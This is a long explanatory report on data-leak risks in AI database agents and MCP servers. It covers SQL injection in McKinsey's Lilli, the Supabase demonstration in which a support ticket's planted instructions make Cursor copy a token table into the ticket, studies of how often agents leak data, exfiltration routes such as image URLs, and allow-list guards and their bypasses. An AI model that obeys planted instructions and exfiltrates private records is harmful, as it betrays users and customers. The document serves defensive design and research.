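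Akamai contacted StarTree on September 30, 2025. On October 14, StarTree added optional OAuth, a standard way of controlling logins. Akamai says that turning it on makes the flaw less serious but that the weak query check is still in the code. The flaw, CVE-2026-49257, has the maximum severity score of 10.0 and affects version 1.1.0 and earlier.

**Alibaba RDS** is a managed database service. Its MCP server helps a model find relevant tables by searching stored descriptions of them. This search required no login either, so anyone who could reach it could read table names and column definitions. Akamai reported the flaw to Alibaba on November 17, 2025. Eight days later Alibaba declined to fix it, calling the report "not applicable", and all versions remain affected. Akamai reported the refusal to the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and vendors handle disclosures, and was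 waiting for a reply when it published its findings.

The Alibaba flaw exposes the database schema but no customer records, whereas Pedro and colleagues' attacker first had to extract the schema from the chatbot. No patch is coming, so operators have to block outside access to that part of the server themselves.

### Field names in McKinsey's Lilli

Lilli is the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey, whose staff use it to chat and to search the firm's documents. CodeWall, a startup that sells automated security testing, published *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* on March 9, 2026, describing an SQL injection flaw in Lilli. CodeWall's AI agent found the flaw, which did not involve Lilli's language model.

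McKinsey had made public the documentation for more than 200 of Lilli's endpoints, the addresses where software accepts requests. Twenty-two of these endpoints required no login, and one of them saved users' searches to the database. It received data as JSON, a format that pairs field names with values. The code correctly passed the values as parameters but joined the field names directly into the SQL. The agent saw those names repeated in database error messages and inferred that an injection was possible. It used the errors to guide fifteen more attempts, after which it was receiving live data.

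Most security tests vary the values in a request but not the field names. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years, and that ZAP, a widely used free scanner, also missed it. The endpoint presumably needed only a few known field names, in which case a fixed list of allowed names would have stopped the attack. Promptfoo, which makes testing tools for AI applications, advises companies to look for code that uses request keys, field names or sort parameters as identifiers.

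CodeWall reported that the following were accessible:

- 46.5 million chat messages, stored as plain text
- 57,000 user accounts
- 728,000 files, including their names
- 3.68 million pieces of documents that Lilli searched for its answers
- 95 configurations containing the system prompts and settings for Lilli's models

It also reported that it could write to the database. Because the system prompts were in the same database, an attacker could have changed how Lilli answered consultants without modifying its code.

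CodeWall informed McKinsey on March 1, and McKinsey closed the open endpoints the next day. The company told The Stack that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else had accessed client data or confidential client information. FStech's *McKinsey working to fix flaws in AI system after hack*, citing the Financial Times, reports that CodeWall reached the names of hundreds of thousands of documents. McKinsey said the files themselves were stored separately and never at risk, according to ig.technology.

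Edward Kiledjian, a security analyst, thinks CodeWall probably found a serious flaw but overstated what it had proved. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), he argues that the company blurred the difference between records it could have reached, records it read and records it took. CodeWall published no screenshots or other evidence, so its totals could be row counts rather than data it retrieved. That would fit its statement that it kept its access to the minimum needed to confirm each flaw. McKinsey's statement covers client information but not staff accounts, so it could be true along with CodeWall's claim that its agent saw at least one real employee identifier.

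Kiledjian also doubts that the agent could have gained full access within two hours, as CodeWall claims, and questions whether McKinsey's disclosure policy permitted tests on a live database. Price maintains that the policy did. He also told The Stack that McKinsey's team read and amended the post before publication. McKinsey therefore had a chance to dispute the figures, but that doesn't mean it confirmed them.

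### How common are such flaws?

Several surveys of MCP servers appeared in 2026, each using a different method. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) scanned source code for suspicious data flows and then had an AI agent try to exploit them. Ananto and colleagues ran servers and sent hostile inputs to their tools. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested servers on the public internet in July. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collected flaws that others had reported.

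| Survey | Servers examined | Flaws | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 code repositories | 106 new | not tested |
| Ananto and colleagues | 273 | 253, in 118 servers | none found |
| Padilla | 414 | 68 reported | one described in detail |
| Shi and colleagues | 45 with known flaws | 53 | 2 |

The low counts of SQL injection partly reflect how the researchers chose and tested the servers. Sun and colleagues looked only for three other kinds of flaw. Ananto and colleagues could use only servers that completed at least one call successfully, which excluded many that need a live database or a password. They found code that executes SQL in 20.3% of the Python repositories they collected and 14.7% of the JavaScript ones. Among the popular servers that Shi and colleagues studied, only 7.1% of tools gave access to a database, so even a high rate of SQL injection in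 those tools would produce few cases. More than half of the 53 flaws they found were command injections, in which input becomes part of an operating-system command. None of the four surveys reports a rate of SQL injection for database servers alone.

In a fifth survey, *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) found at least one potential weakness in 86% of 222 Python servers, a much higher headline figure than in the other four. They analyzed the code mostly with automated tools and did not attack running servers, so some of these weaknesses may not be exploitable. Ananto and colleagues tested running servers and still rejected 103 of their 508 candidate bugs on manual review.

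Padilla's SQL injection case was simpler than the ones above. A document server put the user's search text, an ordinary value, directly into a query. Its maintainer has since released a patch. Padilla reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, but some of these used other protections, such as API keys. In one scan, 106 of 464 servers (23%) offered tools without requiring a credential. Padilla worked alone and could test only servers reachable from the internet.

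Shi and colleagues found that fixes took an average of 37.3 days, close to the 33 days for Apache Doris, and that 4 of 41 fixes left the flaw exploitable. They propose a quicker defense that adds security warnings to the tools' descriptions and has the model reconsider each call before making it, without changing the server's code. In tests with GPT-4o and 792 malicious prompts, this cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 56.61% to 0.04%. Those rates count only attacks, so they don't show how many legitimate calls the model would refuse. The defense also can't stop an attacker who connects directly to the server, as is possible with Apache Pinot, because it works only on calls that go through the model.

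## How retrieved data reaches an attacker

An attacker who uses the chatbot directly can read stolen data in its reply. Someone who plants text in a ticket never sees that reply, so even if the text makes the model read every row of api_tokens, nothing has leaked until the data reaches a place where they can see it.

### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison lists three capabilities that together let an outsider steal data through an agent: reading private data, taking in text that an attacker may have written, and communicating with the outside world.

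A stored injection can steal data only if the model can read private data, reads text an attacker can plant, and has a way to send data out. A support chatbot can hardly do without the first two, since its job is to read customers' records and messages, so the third is usually the easiest to remove. Willison names more than a dozen products in which researchers found such attacks between 2023 and 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the way data got out rather than by making the model immune to planted text.

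Vendors can't do this for users who assemble their own tools. Someone who connects a database server and an e-mail server to the same assistant may complete the trifecta even if neither server has a flaw. The capabilities can also be spread across several agents. In the attack by Naik and colleagues, the SQL agent that fetched the social security numbers had no information about the agent with e-mail. It passed the numbers to the orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work, with a request to send them on. No single agent had all three capabilities, so reviewing each one separately would have missed the combination.

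The chat user needs only private data and an ordinary reply.

### Five ways out

The most obvious way for the chat user to get data is through the chatbot's reply. The main limits are what the database login can read and whether software scans the reply for sensitive data, a defense described below. The ticket writer can also get data this way if staff let the chatbot draft answers to tickets. For example, a draft that contains another customer's phone number leaks it when someone sends the draft.

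An agent that can add a comment, edit a job posting or answer a ticket can put private data in a shared record where an attacker can read it. According to Willison, GitHub's official MCP server allowed a version of this attack. The server could read public issues, which anyone can file, and fetch files from private repositories. It could also open pull requests, which are proposed code changes that an attacker could then read.

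If an agent can open web addresses, the model can leak a secret by putting it in the address of an outbound request to the attacker's server, which records it. Willison describes a demonstration by PromptArmor, a security company, against Google's coding tool Antigravity. A web page posing as an integration guide hid instructions in text one pixel high. Google's model Gemini collected credentials from the user's files and then had a browser agent visit the attacker's site to send them.

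The agent may not need a web tool, because the chat window can make the request. Many chat interfaces display an image when the model's reply includes its web address. The reader's browser fetches the image automatically, and if the address points to the attacker's server, the attacker receives whatever the model wrote into it. A link works the same way, but the reader has to click it. An application can prevent this by showing replies as plain text or by loading images only from its own servers.

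Staff may not notice such attacks. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested them in 480 runs, and in 95% of the successful ones the data left only through network requests, while the visible reply remained harmless. A scanner that reads only replies would have missed those leaks. *Silent Egress* also tried splitting the secret across several requests, which makes each request harder to recognize. However, the more complicated instructions failed more often, and the leak rate per request fell from 96.7% to 26.3%.

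Error messages are a narrower channel. Some database errors quote the value that caused the failure, so a query that fails on a secret row can reveal part of it. Others reveal the structure of the query. Lilli's error messages, for example, showed CodeWall's agent how its input entered the query. Ordinary web applications log the details and show visitors a generic message, but an SQL agent needs the error to correct its query. The application can pass it the type of error and the column involved, and leave out the values.

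Logs and outside services can expose data without any prompt injection. When a company uses a hosted model, every row the model reads goes to the model's provider. Developers also tend to record prompts and query results for debugging, sometimes with an outside monitoring company, and anyone who gains access to those records can read the rows too. The agent itself may also be able to read logs. Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases for application developers, has an MCP server that includes a tool for querying a project's logs. An agent with this tool can read a token copied into those logs, even if a table allow-list protects the table the token came from. Audits usually need the text of each query and the name of whoever ran it, but rarely the results.

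### The Supabase demonstration

In mid-2025 General Analysis, an AI security company, used Supabase's MCP server to show how an attacker could extract a table of secrets with one support ticket. Willison (2025) summarized the attack in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, and Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes who held which login. Pomerium sells a gateway for MCP servers and recommends one as the remedy, but its account of the roles matches Willison's.

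| Who | Database login | What the login allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, here the attacker | `anon` | creating their own tickets and messages |
| Support staff | `support` | reading and answering tickets, but no sensitive tables |
| Developer's coding assistant, Cursor | `service_role` | any SQL on any table |

The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker files a ticket through the public form. Its message contains instructions addressed to the coding assistant.
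2. A developer asks Cursor to show the latest support tickets.
3. Cursor queries the database through Supabase's MCP server and reads the attacker's message as part of the result.
4. Cursor follows the instructions. It reads the private table `integration_tokens` and inserts the contents as a new message in the same ticket.
5. The attacker reloads the ticket page and reads the tokens.

The database had row-level security, rules that decide which rows each login may see. These rules worked for the customer's login, which the attacker used only to view messages in their own ticket. But Cursor connected as `service_role`, which Supabase exempts from row-level security by design, so no rule applied when Cursor read the tokens or wrote them into the ticket. Pomerium concludes that the attack violated no database permissions.

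With the support login, Cursor could not have read the tokens. It could presumably still have copied other customers' messages into the attacker's ticket, since support staff read and answer everybody's tickets. A narrower login therefore reduces what an attacker can take, but does not stop data from reaching the attacker through the ticket.

The attacker's instructions came in through the ticket, and the tokens went out through it. Willison notes that most attacks of this type depend on a user who has combined several MCP servers, but Supabase's server alone supplied all three parts of the trifecta. Read-only mode would have blocked the insert in step 4, so the tokens couldn't have left through the ticket. It wouldn't have stopped Cursor from reading them, and another tool in the same assistant could have sent them elsewhere.

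### Supabase's reply

Supabase responded in September 2025 with *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), which accepts that connecting an agent to a live database without further safeguards can leak data, but disputes how General Analysis presented the problem. The company wrote that no customer had reported a leak through MCP, and that the weakness comes from the way language models use tools, whichever vendor's server is involved. It also objected that MCP does not "bypass" row-level security, but conceded that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. These statements are compatible with Pomerium's account. The database enforced its rules, but the agent used a login to which they don't apply.

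Supabase says developers can limit the server by making it read-only, restricting it to a single project, and choosing which groups of tools the model can use. It had also added text around query results warning the model not to follow instructions inside them, tested this on weaker models that are easier to fool, and experimented with models that classify dangerous content. Supabase wrote that these measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it". It therefore advises developers never to connect agents directly to production data and to use development copies or anonymized records instead.

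In later documentation, Supabase relaxes that advice and tells developers to connect to a production project only when a task requires it, with read-only mode on, few tools enabled and the narrowest query that will do. It still calls the warnings around query results "not foolproof" and tells developers not to give the server to their customers.

Read-only mode is the strongest of these protections because it runs the model's queries under a database login that can't write. Supabase recommends using it by default, but a connection can write unless the developer sets a parameter in the server's address.

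Newer versions of the server can also ask for confirmation when they detect destructive SQL. An insert that copies tokens into a ticket isn't destructive, so this check might well miss it. Supabase warns that the check can miss operations and that some assistants answer confirmation requests automatically. The older safeguard, which makes the user approve each tool call, depends on the developer reading every query. Supabase warns that users tire of doing so and that an assistant's window may not show the whole call.

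### How often agents leak what they have read

The Supabase demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar attack on a simulated banking assistant in AgentDojo, a widely used test environment where agents carry out everyday tasks and some of the data they read contains planted instructions. The banking tasks involve 11 tools for functions such as payments and account details. The assistant has no SQL tool, but, like an SQL agent, it has private records in its prompt when it reads the attacker's text.

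The planted text contained an instruction for the assistant to e-mail the user's data to an outside address before finishing its task. The researchers wrote four versions, one to obtain ordinary personal data such as the account balance and address, one to obtain only the password, and two to obtain the password and one or two other items. They ran each version on 16 tasks with six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks succeeded about 20% of the time on average, and Llama 4 was the most vulnerable, at 40%.

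Disclosure rates depended strongly on the type of data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet disclosed ordinary personal data in 93% of cases, but a request for the password alone failed every time on every model except Llama 4. The researchers suggest that safety training has made models less likely to disclose passwords. Mixed requests weakened this protection somewhat. When the text asked for the password and one other item, GPT-3.5 disclosed the password in 3 of the 16 tasks (18.75%) and Llama 4 in 2 (12.5%). With two other items, most of the models sometimes disclosed it. A system that relies on the model to withhold sensitive data would therefore protect `api_tokens` better than the customers' phone numbers, but it would not protect either reliably.

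Alizadeh and colleagues then wrote 32 more tasks and tested GPT-4o on all 48, where attacks succeeded about 15% of the time. Tasks that involved looking up account or login details were more vulnerable than payments, probably because the planted request resembled the real one. This suggests that text-to-SQL is also vulnerable, since nearly every task there is a lookup. Two of AgentDojo's defenses, one that detects planted instructions and one that repeats the user's request after each tool call, had stopped every attack on the original 16 tasks, but no defense stopped every attack on the larger set.

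In some of these successes, the data may not have reached the attacker. In several of the paper's sample responses, the model puts the balance in its reply instead of in an e-mail. *IterInject* (2026) refined its planted texts after each failure and separately counted how often a model extracted the private data and how often it also sent the data out.

| Model family | Extracted the data | Also sent it out |
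|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 100.0% | 89.8% |
| MiniMax | 75.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen | 62.5% | 60.2% |
| GLM | 25.0% | 22.7% |

MiniMax often stopped before sending data out. The other three models usually sent whatever they had extracted, so a developer can't rely on a model to withhold it.

Newer models resist the standard attacks much better. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested an AgentDojo banking attack on two current models, using 20 combinations of task and attack for each, and none succeeded. With so few trials, the true success rate for each model could still be about 14%, and the attack aimed for outcomes such as an unauthorized payment, not leaked data. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that a fixed attack succeeded in less than 10% of cases on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, while an attack that adapts to its target reached 13.2% on the banking tasks.

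Changing the wording has a similar effect. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), ten types of injection all failed against GPT-4o, but the strongest new wordings, such as one that described the secret as a required "integrity signature", leaked it every time. The paper notes that its rates depend on the wordings it chose. GPT-4o is also an old model now. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) compared direct orders with instructions tied to a trigger. Direct orders almost never worked on any model except the small Llama 3.1, while triggered instructions got models to send or share private data in 0% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. That test counted only actual tool calls, such as sending an e-mail, so it measured the outbound step.

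### Designs that cut the path

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, assume that the model will sometimes obey planted text. They propose that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. Their designs do this by limiting what the agent can do, so each makes the agent somewhat less useful.

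The strictest design lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. The actions can be prepared queries like Bogliolo's fixed tools, which only answer questions that a developer foresaw, but here the rows go straight to the user. Text in a retrieved ticket therefore can't influence the model, but the model can't summarize the results either.

A looser design fixes the plan before the model reads any rows. To summarize new tickets, for example, the model plans one query on the tickets table and one summary. A planted instruction to read `api_tokens` has no effect because that query isn't in the plan. But the model still reads the tickets to write the summary, so planted text can make it falsify the summary or insert an image address that sends other customers' messages to the attacker. The plan therefore also has to fix the recipient of any e-mail, and the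 display has to block outside images. The drawback is that the model can't choose its next query based on the last result, which is the reason for using an agent instead of a chain.

Other designs keep query results away from the model that has tools. In one, the application gives each ticket to a separate model that has no tools and can return only a label from a fixed list, such as "refund" or "delivery". A malicious ticket can then cause only a wrong label, but staff get counts and categories instead of a free-text summary. In a more flexible version, the separate model can write text, which the main model passes along as a variable without seeing its contents. Ordinary software fills in the contents at the end. An attacker can still control what the separate model writes, so whoever receives the text, or the program that displays it, has to treat it as untrusted.

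Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply these ideas to an SQL agent that also writes and runs Python code to analyze the results. An unprotected version lets people with no SQL or Python skills analyze their data, and leaves both the database and the Python interpreter open to attack. They consider these protections:

| Protection | What it leaves open | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Generated code processes the rows and no model reads them | attacks through the user's own question | the agent can't examine the results and decide whether it needs another query |
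| Python runs in a sandbox with only the connections it needs | data that leaves through the analysis or its charts | none |
| The user approves every step | mistakes by tired users | too many requests for routine use |
| Filters check all text going into and out of the model | attacks designed to fool the filter | false alarms and extra computing |

The option in the first row protects best against the ticket writer and still allows a single query with analysis and a chart, which is enough for many business questions. It doesn't suit a support team, whose questions are often about what customers wrote, and it doesn't protect against a chat user who asks for other people's data. For that attacker, the researchers suggest that the application delete the request from the prompt after the model has turned it into a query, so the request can't influence how the model presents the results. The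 request has already shaped the query by then, so the login's permissions still have to limit which rows the query returns.

*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) objects that such patterns restrict agents to predefined queries and force developers to predict all the data that future tasks will need. The objection applies to the fixed menu of queries. It is weaker against the other designs, in which the model writes a new query for each question but cannot react to the results. The paper instead proposes enforcing rules on how data may flow from the database into a prompt, which belongs with the access limits described below.

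The SQL case study analyzes the structure of each design but doesn't measure attack rates or lost accuracy. The closest measurement comes from Alizadeh and colleagues, who tested a less strict variant of the fixed plan in which the model limits itself in advance to the tools its task needs. This cut the attack's success rate on GPT-4o to 3.1% on the original 16 tasks and to near zero on the larger set, with some loss of usefulness. This filter can't help when the task itself needs the tool the attacker wants to misuse, such as e-mail.

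In that case, a check outside the model can limit which recipients the tool can send to. *aiAuthZ* tested a gateway with a strict list of approved recipients. The gateway blocked the calls that models directed to the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 100% to 80%. A support application would probably lose less, since it rarely has a good reason to send a customer's data to a new address.

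## How table allow-lists are built

The support application's allow-list limits the chatbot to the tickets and orders tables. The service account can read other tables, so code between the model and the database, called a table guard, has to enforce the list. The guard can hide the other tables' names from the model, search each query's text for table names, or parse the query and check every table it reaches.

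### Hiding table names

A guard can filter the schema in the model's prompt and the output of any tool that lists tables, so the chatbot would see only the tickets and orders tables. This shortens the prompt and makes accidental queries on other tables less likely, because the model rarely queries a table it has never seen.

Showing the model only the allowed tables doesn't stop a deliberate attempt to read others, because the application still runs whatever SQL the model writes. A chat user can mention a likely table name, such as `customers`. The model can also look the names up in `information_schema`, a set of tables in which many databases describe their contents.

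Apache Airflow, open-source software for scheduling data-processing jobs, released a guard of this kind in April 2026. Its SQLToolset gives an agent four tools, which list tables, describe a table's columns, check a query without running it, and run a query. A developer can pass it a list called `allowed_tables`, which affected only the first two tools until June 2026. The documentation at the time, Apache Airflow's *Toolsets*, called the list a "metadata filter" and warned that an agent limited to `orders` could still read a table called `secrets`.

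The developers had chosen this deliberately. Kaxil Naik, who proposed the feature in March, argued that finding every table in a query is hard and error-prone because SQL has subqueries, aliases and syntax that differs between vendors. A check that sometimes failed would give users a "false sense of security", so the proposal left access control to the database's own permissions.

### Matching names in the query text

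The simplest check on the query itself is a text search. The code can refuse any query that contains `api_tokens`, or it can compare each word after FROM or JOIN with a list of allowed tables. Either version takes a few lines. The Pinot server's test that a query began with SELECT was similar, but it looked for a type of command instead of a table.

A text search matches words regardless of their role in the query. Suppose an employee asks for tickets in which customers mention "api_tokens". The query reads only the tickets table, but the guard blocks it because the forbidden word appears as a search value. SQL also uses FROM for things other than tables. The expression `EXTRACT(DAY FROM orders.date)` gets the day from a date, but a search for words after FROM would wrongly match `orders.date` as a table.

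Those mistakes only inconvenience honest users. Letting a forbidden query through is more serious, and it is hard to rule out because SQL allows many ways to write the same table reference.

### Parsing the query

A parser turns the query into a syntax tree, where a table and a piece of text are different kinds of node. Kaxil Naik (2026), in *Enforce SQLToolset allowed_tables on queries, not just discovery*, gave Airflow a guard that works on this tree, using an open-source parser called sqlglot. Version 0.5.0 released it in June. The guard works in eight steps:

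1. Parse the query in the database's own dialect. By default, MySQL interprets text between double quotation marks as a value, while PostgreSQL interprets it as a name. A guard using the wrong dialect could therefore mistake a table for a piece of text. Airflow takes the dialect from the database connection and refuses any query that doesn't parse.
2. Reject input with more than one statement. A semicolon can separate a harmless SELECT from a second command that does something else.
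3. Permit only chosen types of statement. In its default read-only mode, Airflow accepts SELECT queries and the commands DESCRIBE and SHOW, which report on the database's structure. It also searches the whole tree for commands that change data, because an EXPLAIN command, which asks how the database would run a query, can contain a DELETE. If the developer allows writes, Airflow skips this step but still checks the tables.
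4. Walk the tree and collect every table, including those in subqueries, in joins, and in commands that write data.
5. Set aside names that the query defines for itself. A query can use WITH to give a subquery a temporary name, called a common table expression, and then refer to it like a table. The guard shouldn't look for this name on the list.
6. Resolve each remaining table to its full name, which has three parts: catalog, schema and table. A catalog is usually a whole database, and a schema in this sense is a named group of tables inside it. Queries often give only the table, so Airflow fills in a schema that the developer has configured.
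7. Compare the full name with the list, ignoring upper and lower case. Airflow's list entries never include a catalog, so a query that names another database can't match any of them.
8. Refuse the query if any part of it reaches data in a way that the guard can't resolve to a table name.

The fifth step is the hardest to get right, because a query can give a subquery the same name as a real table. The name may refer to the subquery in one place and the table in another, so the guard can't ignore it everywhere and instead follows the database's scope rules. A name defined in a WITH clause applies only inside the query that the clause belongs to. Within the clause, a subquery can use only names defined before it, unless the clause is declared recursive, in which case the subquery can also refer to itself. A name with a schema in front of it always refers to a real table, and so does the target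 of a write, because a database can't write to a name defined in a WITH clause.

For the sixth step, the developer has to make the guard's default schema match the database's rule for finding a table when a query omits the schema. Without a default, the guard treats `orders` and `public.orders` as different tables and refuses one of them, even though PostgreSQL usually treats them as the same.

The guard runs before the query. When it refuses a query, it returns an error that names the forbidden tables, and the model can try again with a permitted one. The message is the same whether or not the table exists, so an attacker can't use refusals to find out which tables the database contains.

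### Three queries against the support application

Suppose the support application uses this guard with PostgreSQL in read-only mode. The default schema is `public`, and the list contains tickets and orders.

A member of staff asks what the customers who wrote tickets have ordered since the start of November. The model writes:

```sql
WITH recent AS (
  SELECT customer_id, item FROM orders WHERE date >= '2026-11-01'
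)
SELECT tickets.subject, recent.item
FROM tickets JOIN recent ON recent.customer_id = tickets.customer_id
```

The three table nodes in the tree are `orders`, `tickets` and `recent`. The guard ignores `recent` because the query defines it in a WITH clause whose scope includes that reference. It resolves the other two to `public.orders` and `public.tickets`. Both are on the allow-list, so the query runs.

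Next, someone asks which tickets came from customers who have an API token:

```sql
SELECT subject FROM tickets
WHERE customer_id IN (SELECT customer_id FROM api_tokens)
```

The result would contain only ticket subjects, and a guard that checked only the outer query would allow the query. Walking the whole tree also finds `api_tokens` in the subquery. That table isn't on the list, so the guard rejects the query. Otherwise, the result would have revealed which customers have a token, though not the tokens themselves.

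Finally, someone asks how many orders arrive on each day of the month, including days without any:

```sql
SELECT d, COUNT(orders.item)
FROM generate_series(1, 31) AS d
LEFT JOIN orders ON EXTRACT(DAY FROM orders.date) = d
GROUP BY d
```

The query uses the function `generate_series` in place of a table to produce the numbers 1 to 31. The function call has no table name to look up, so the guard rejects the query. This query is harmless, but another function in the same position could fetch rows from a different database, and a table allow-list can't be used to tell the two apart. The model can still answer the question by generating the numbers with a recursive `WITH`, which the guard can check.

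### What Airflow refuses outright

When an allow-list is active, Airflow rejects several constructs regardless of which tables they involve. Apache Airflow's *Changelog* (2026) records most of these restrictions under version 0.5.0 and the one in the last row of the table under version 0.7.0, from August.

| Refused construct | Why the list can't settle it | What honest queries lose |
|---|---|---|
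| Table names in quotation marks | PostgreSQL can treat `"Orders"` and `orders` as different tables, but the guard ignores case | tables whose names need quoting, such as those created with capital letters |
| Comments | some databases execute text that the parser takes for a comment | queries in which the model explains its steps |
| Tables in other databases | list entries don't name a database | joins across databases |
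| Functions used as tables | there is no table name to check | generated lists of numbers or dates |
| SHOW | it reports on more than one table | little, since the tools already list the permitted tables |
| TABLE followed by a name, a short form of SELECT | sqlglot misreads it | nothing, since SELECT does the same |
| Commands such as EXEC, which run stored or assembled SQL | the parser can't see the SQL that will run | stored procedures |
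| COPY, and any function sqlglot doesn't recognize | some functions read files or run SQL passed to them as text | some JSON functions and the company's own functions |

Rejecting every comment is a blunt rule, but in the pull request for the change, kaxil argued that it prevents the whole class of problems, so the developers don't have to fix each variant separately. The rule on quotation marks is narrower than the changelog suggests. The code applies it only to the names of tables, schemas and databases, so quoted column names pass.

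The function rule can block functions that ordinary reports use. Common functions such as COUNT and SUM pass, but PostgreSQL's `json_build_object`, which packages values as JSON, does not unless a developer adds it to a second list, `allowed_functions`. According to the current version of Apache Airflow's *Toolsets*, the project chose to allow only listed functions because a list of dangerous ones would be endless, would differ between databases, and would let through any function that someone forgot. The rule applies only when the developer has set a table list. Without one, an agent can call any function that its database login permits.

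A strict guard can also refuse queries by mistake. The first draft of Airflow's check required every table-like name in a command that writes data to be on the list. A reviewer, gopidesupavan, pointed out that this blocked a legitimate command that read from `orders` through a temporary name and wrote the result back to `orders`. Kaxil Naik changed the rule so that only the target of the write always counts as a real table.

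Airflow's documentation doesn't report how often the guard refuses legitimate queries. Many refusals probably add only one more model call, because the error message explains the problem and the model can usually rewrite the query. But some questions still can't be answered, such as any about a table with capital letters in its name.

### The dispute over a "false sense of security"

Kaxil Naik argued in March against checking queries, then wrote the check in June. The June version still describes the check as no substitute for database permissions, and the current documentation calls it "not a security boundary". In both March and June, he advised developers to give the agent a database login that can read only the tables it needs. The two positions differ on whether an imperfect check is worth having as well.

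The March warning that parsing is error-prone has since proved correct. The tests that Kaxil Naik added with the guard include twelve queries labeled as known bypasses. In August, version 0.7.0 closed another way around the guard, which used functions and the COPY command. In November, version 1.1.0 included a fix to keep the check working with newer releases of sqlglot. A parsing guard therefore needs maintenance for as long as the application runs, even if the table list never changes.

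Enforcement helps because the old setting stopped almost nobody. An attacker needed only the name of a table and a model that would query it. Now the attacker has to get the model to write a query that sqlglot and the database interpret differently, or one that calls a function the developer has wrongly trusted. This is much harder for someone who controls only a chat message or the text of a ticket. The guard also helps when there is no attacker, because the error directs an agent that queries the wrong table back to a permitted one.

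The March argument would still be stronger if developers relied on the list and left the database login with broad access. Nobody appears to have measured how often developers do this. But the older design was worse in this respect, because a developer who saw a setting called `allowed_tables` and skipped the warning would have assumed that it restricted queries. Enforcement is the better choice, as long as developers also restrict the login.

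### Allow-lists and block-lists

An allow-list names the tables the model may use, and a block-list names those it may not. The two can have the same effect when first written. In the support application, allowing tickets and orders is equivalent to blocking customers and api_tokens.

Allow-lists and block-lists work differently when the database changes. Suppose the company adds a table called refunds, which holds customers' bank account numbers. With an allow-list, the chatbot can't read the table until someone adds it to the list. Staff will soon notice that the chatbot can't answer questions about refunds, and someone will have to decide whether it should. With a block-list, the chatbot can read the account numbers as soon as the table exists, and no error message alerts anyone.

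LangChain offers both kinds of list in `SQLDatabase`, the class its SQL chains use to connect to a database. The developer can set `include_tables` or `ignore_tables`, but not both. According to LangChain's source code, `ignore_tables` takes every table in the database at startup and removes the ignored ones, so a new table becomes visible the next time the application starts. By default, the schema description in the prompt also contains three sample rows from each visible table, with long values cut to 100 characters, which is enough for a bank account number. A new table could therefore put customers' data in the prompt even if no one has asked about it.

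LangChain handles renamed tables more safely. If a table on either list doesn't exist in the database, the class raises an error, so renaming api_tokens would stop the application from connecting instead of silently exposing the tokens.

An allow-list can also fail open if the software treats an empty list as no list. Up to version 0.9.0, Airflow accepted an empty `allowed_tables` and gave the agent access to every table in the schema. This could easily happen by accident, for example when a program loaded the list from a configuration file and found nothing there. Since version 0.10.0, released in September 2026, Airflow has rejected an empty list with an error, and developers who want to permit every table have to leave the setting out. LangChain's class still shows every table when `include_tables` is empty.

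An allow-list takes more work than a block-list because a company with hundreds of tables has to decide on each one. A developer in a hurry may allow them all. A block-list is reasonable for a database that has few sensitive tables and rarely changes, but somebody has to review every new table before the model can reach it.

### LangChain and an older SQL firewall

Both of LangChain's settings work like Airflow's before June. They filter the list of tables and the schema description, but the method that runs queries passes the SQL to the database without checking either setting. Developers could easily mistake them for access controls. The *SqlDatabase* documentation for LangChain's JavaScript version recommends the equivalent settings to limit which tables "can/cannot be accessed".

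A fix may be slow to arrive. According to a guide from Render, a cloud hosting company, the library containing the Python class is frozen and the class has no successor package yet. The guide advises developers to rely on database permissions instead. LangChain's current tutorial, *Build a SQL agent*, doesn't use the class. It builds four small tools without table lists and warns that they are for demonstration only. One tool asks a model to check each query for eight SQL mistakes, such as wrong data types, before it runs, but none of the eight concerns which tables the query may read. The tutorial leaves that check to the developer and recommends narrow database permissions.

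Checking which tables a query uses is older than text-to-SQL. An SQL firewall inspects the queries that an application sends and blocks those that break its rules. Cossack Labs' *tables filters* describes a firewall that compares only a query's tables with a list, ignoring the query's structure and values. It can allow or deny queries on that basis, but it checks only SELECT and INSERT, so a DELETE on a forbidden table would pass unless another rule stopped it.

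Its allow rule is also stricter than a normal allow-list, because a query passes only if it uses every table on the list and no others. With a list of `EMPLOYEE` and `EMPLOYEE_TBL`, the firewall permits a query that joins the two and denies one that uses only `EMPLOYEE`. The support application would need three rules, one each for tickets, orders, and both together, and ten tables would need up to 1,023. This is practical for a traditional application, where programmers wrote all the queries in advance. A model that writes a new query for each question can use any combination of tables, so it needs a guard that checks each table separately, as Airflow's does.

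## How table guards have been bypassed

An attacker bypasses a table guard with a query that the guard approves but that does something the developer wanted to prevent. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and vendors published a series of flaws that allow this, some in guards with a table allow-list and others in checks meant to stop an agent from changing data or calling dangerous functions. Both kinds matter to a company that relies on an allow-list, because a query that calls a function to read a file from the server's disk may not name any table for the list to check.

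| Gap in the guard | What gets through | General fix |
|---|---|---|
| It searches the query's text for patterns | the same call in another spelling | compare names taken from the syntax tree |
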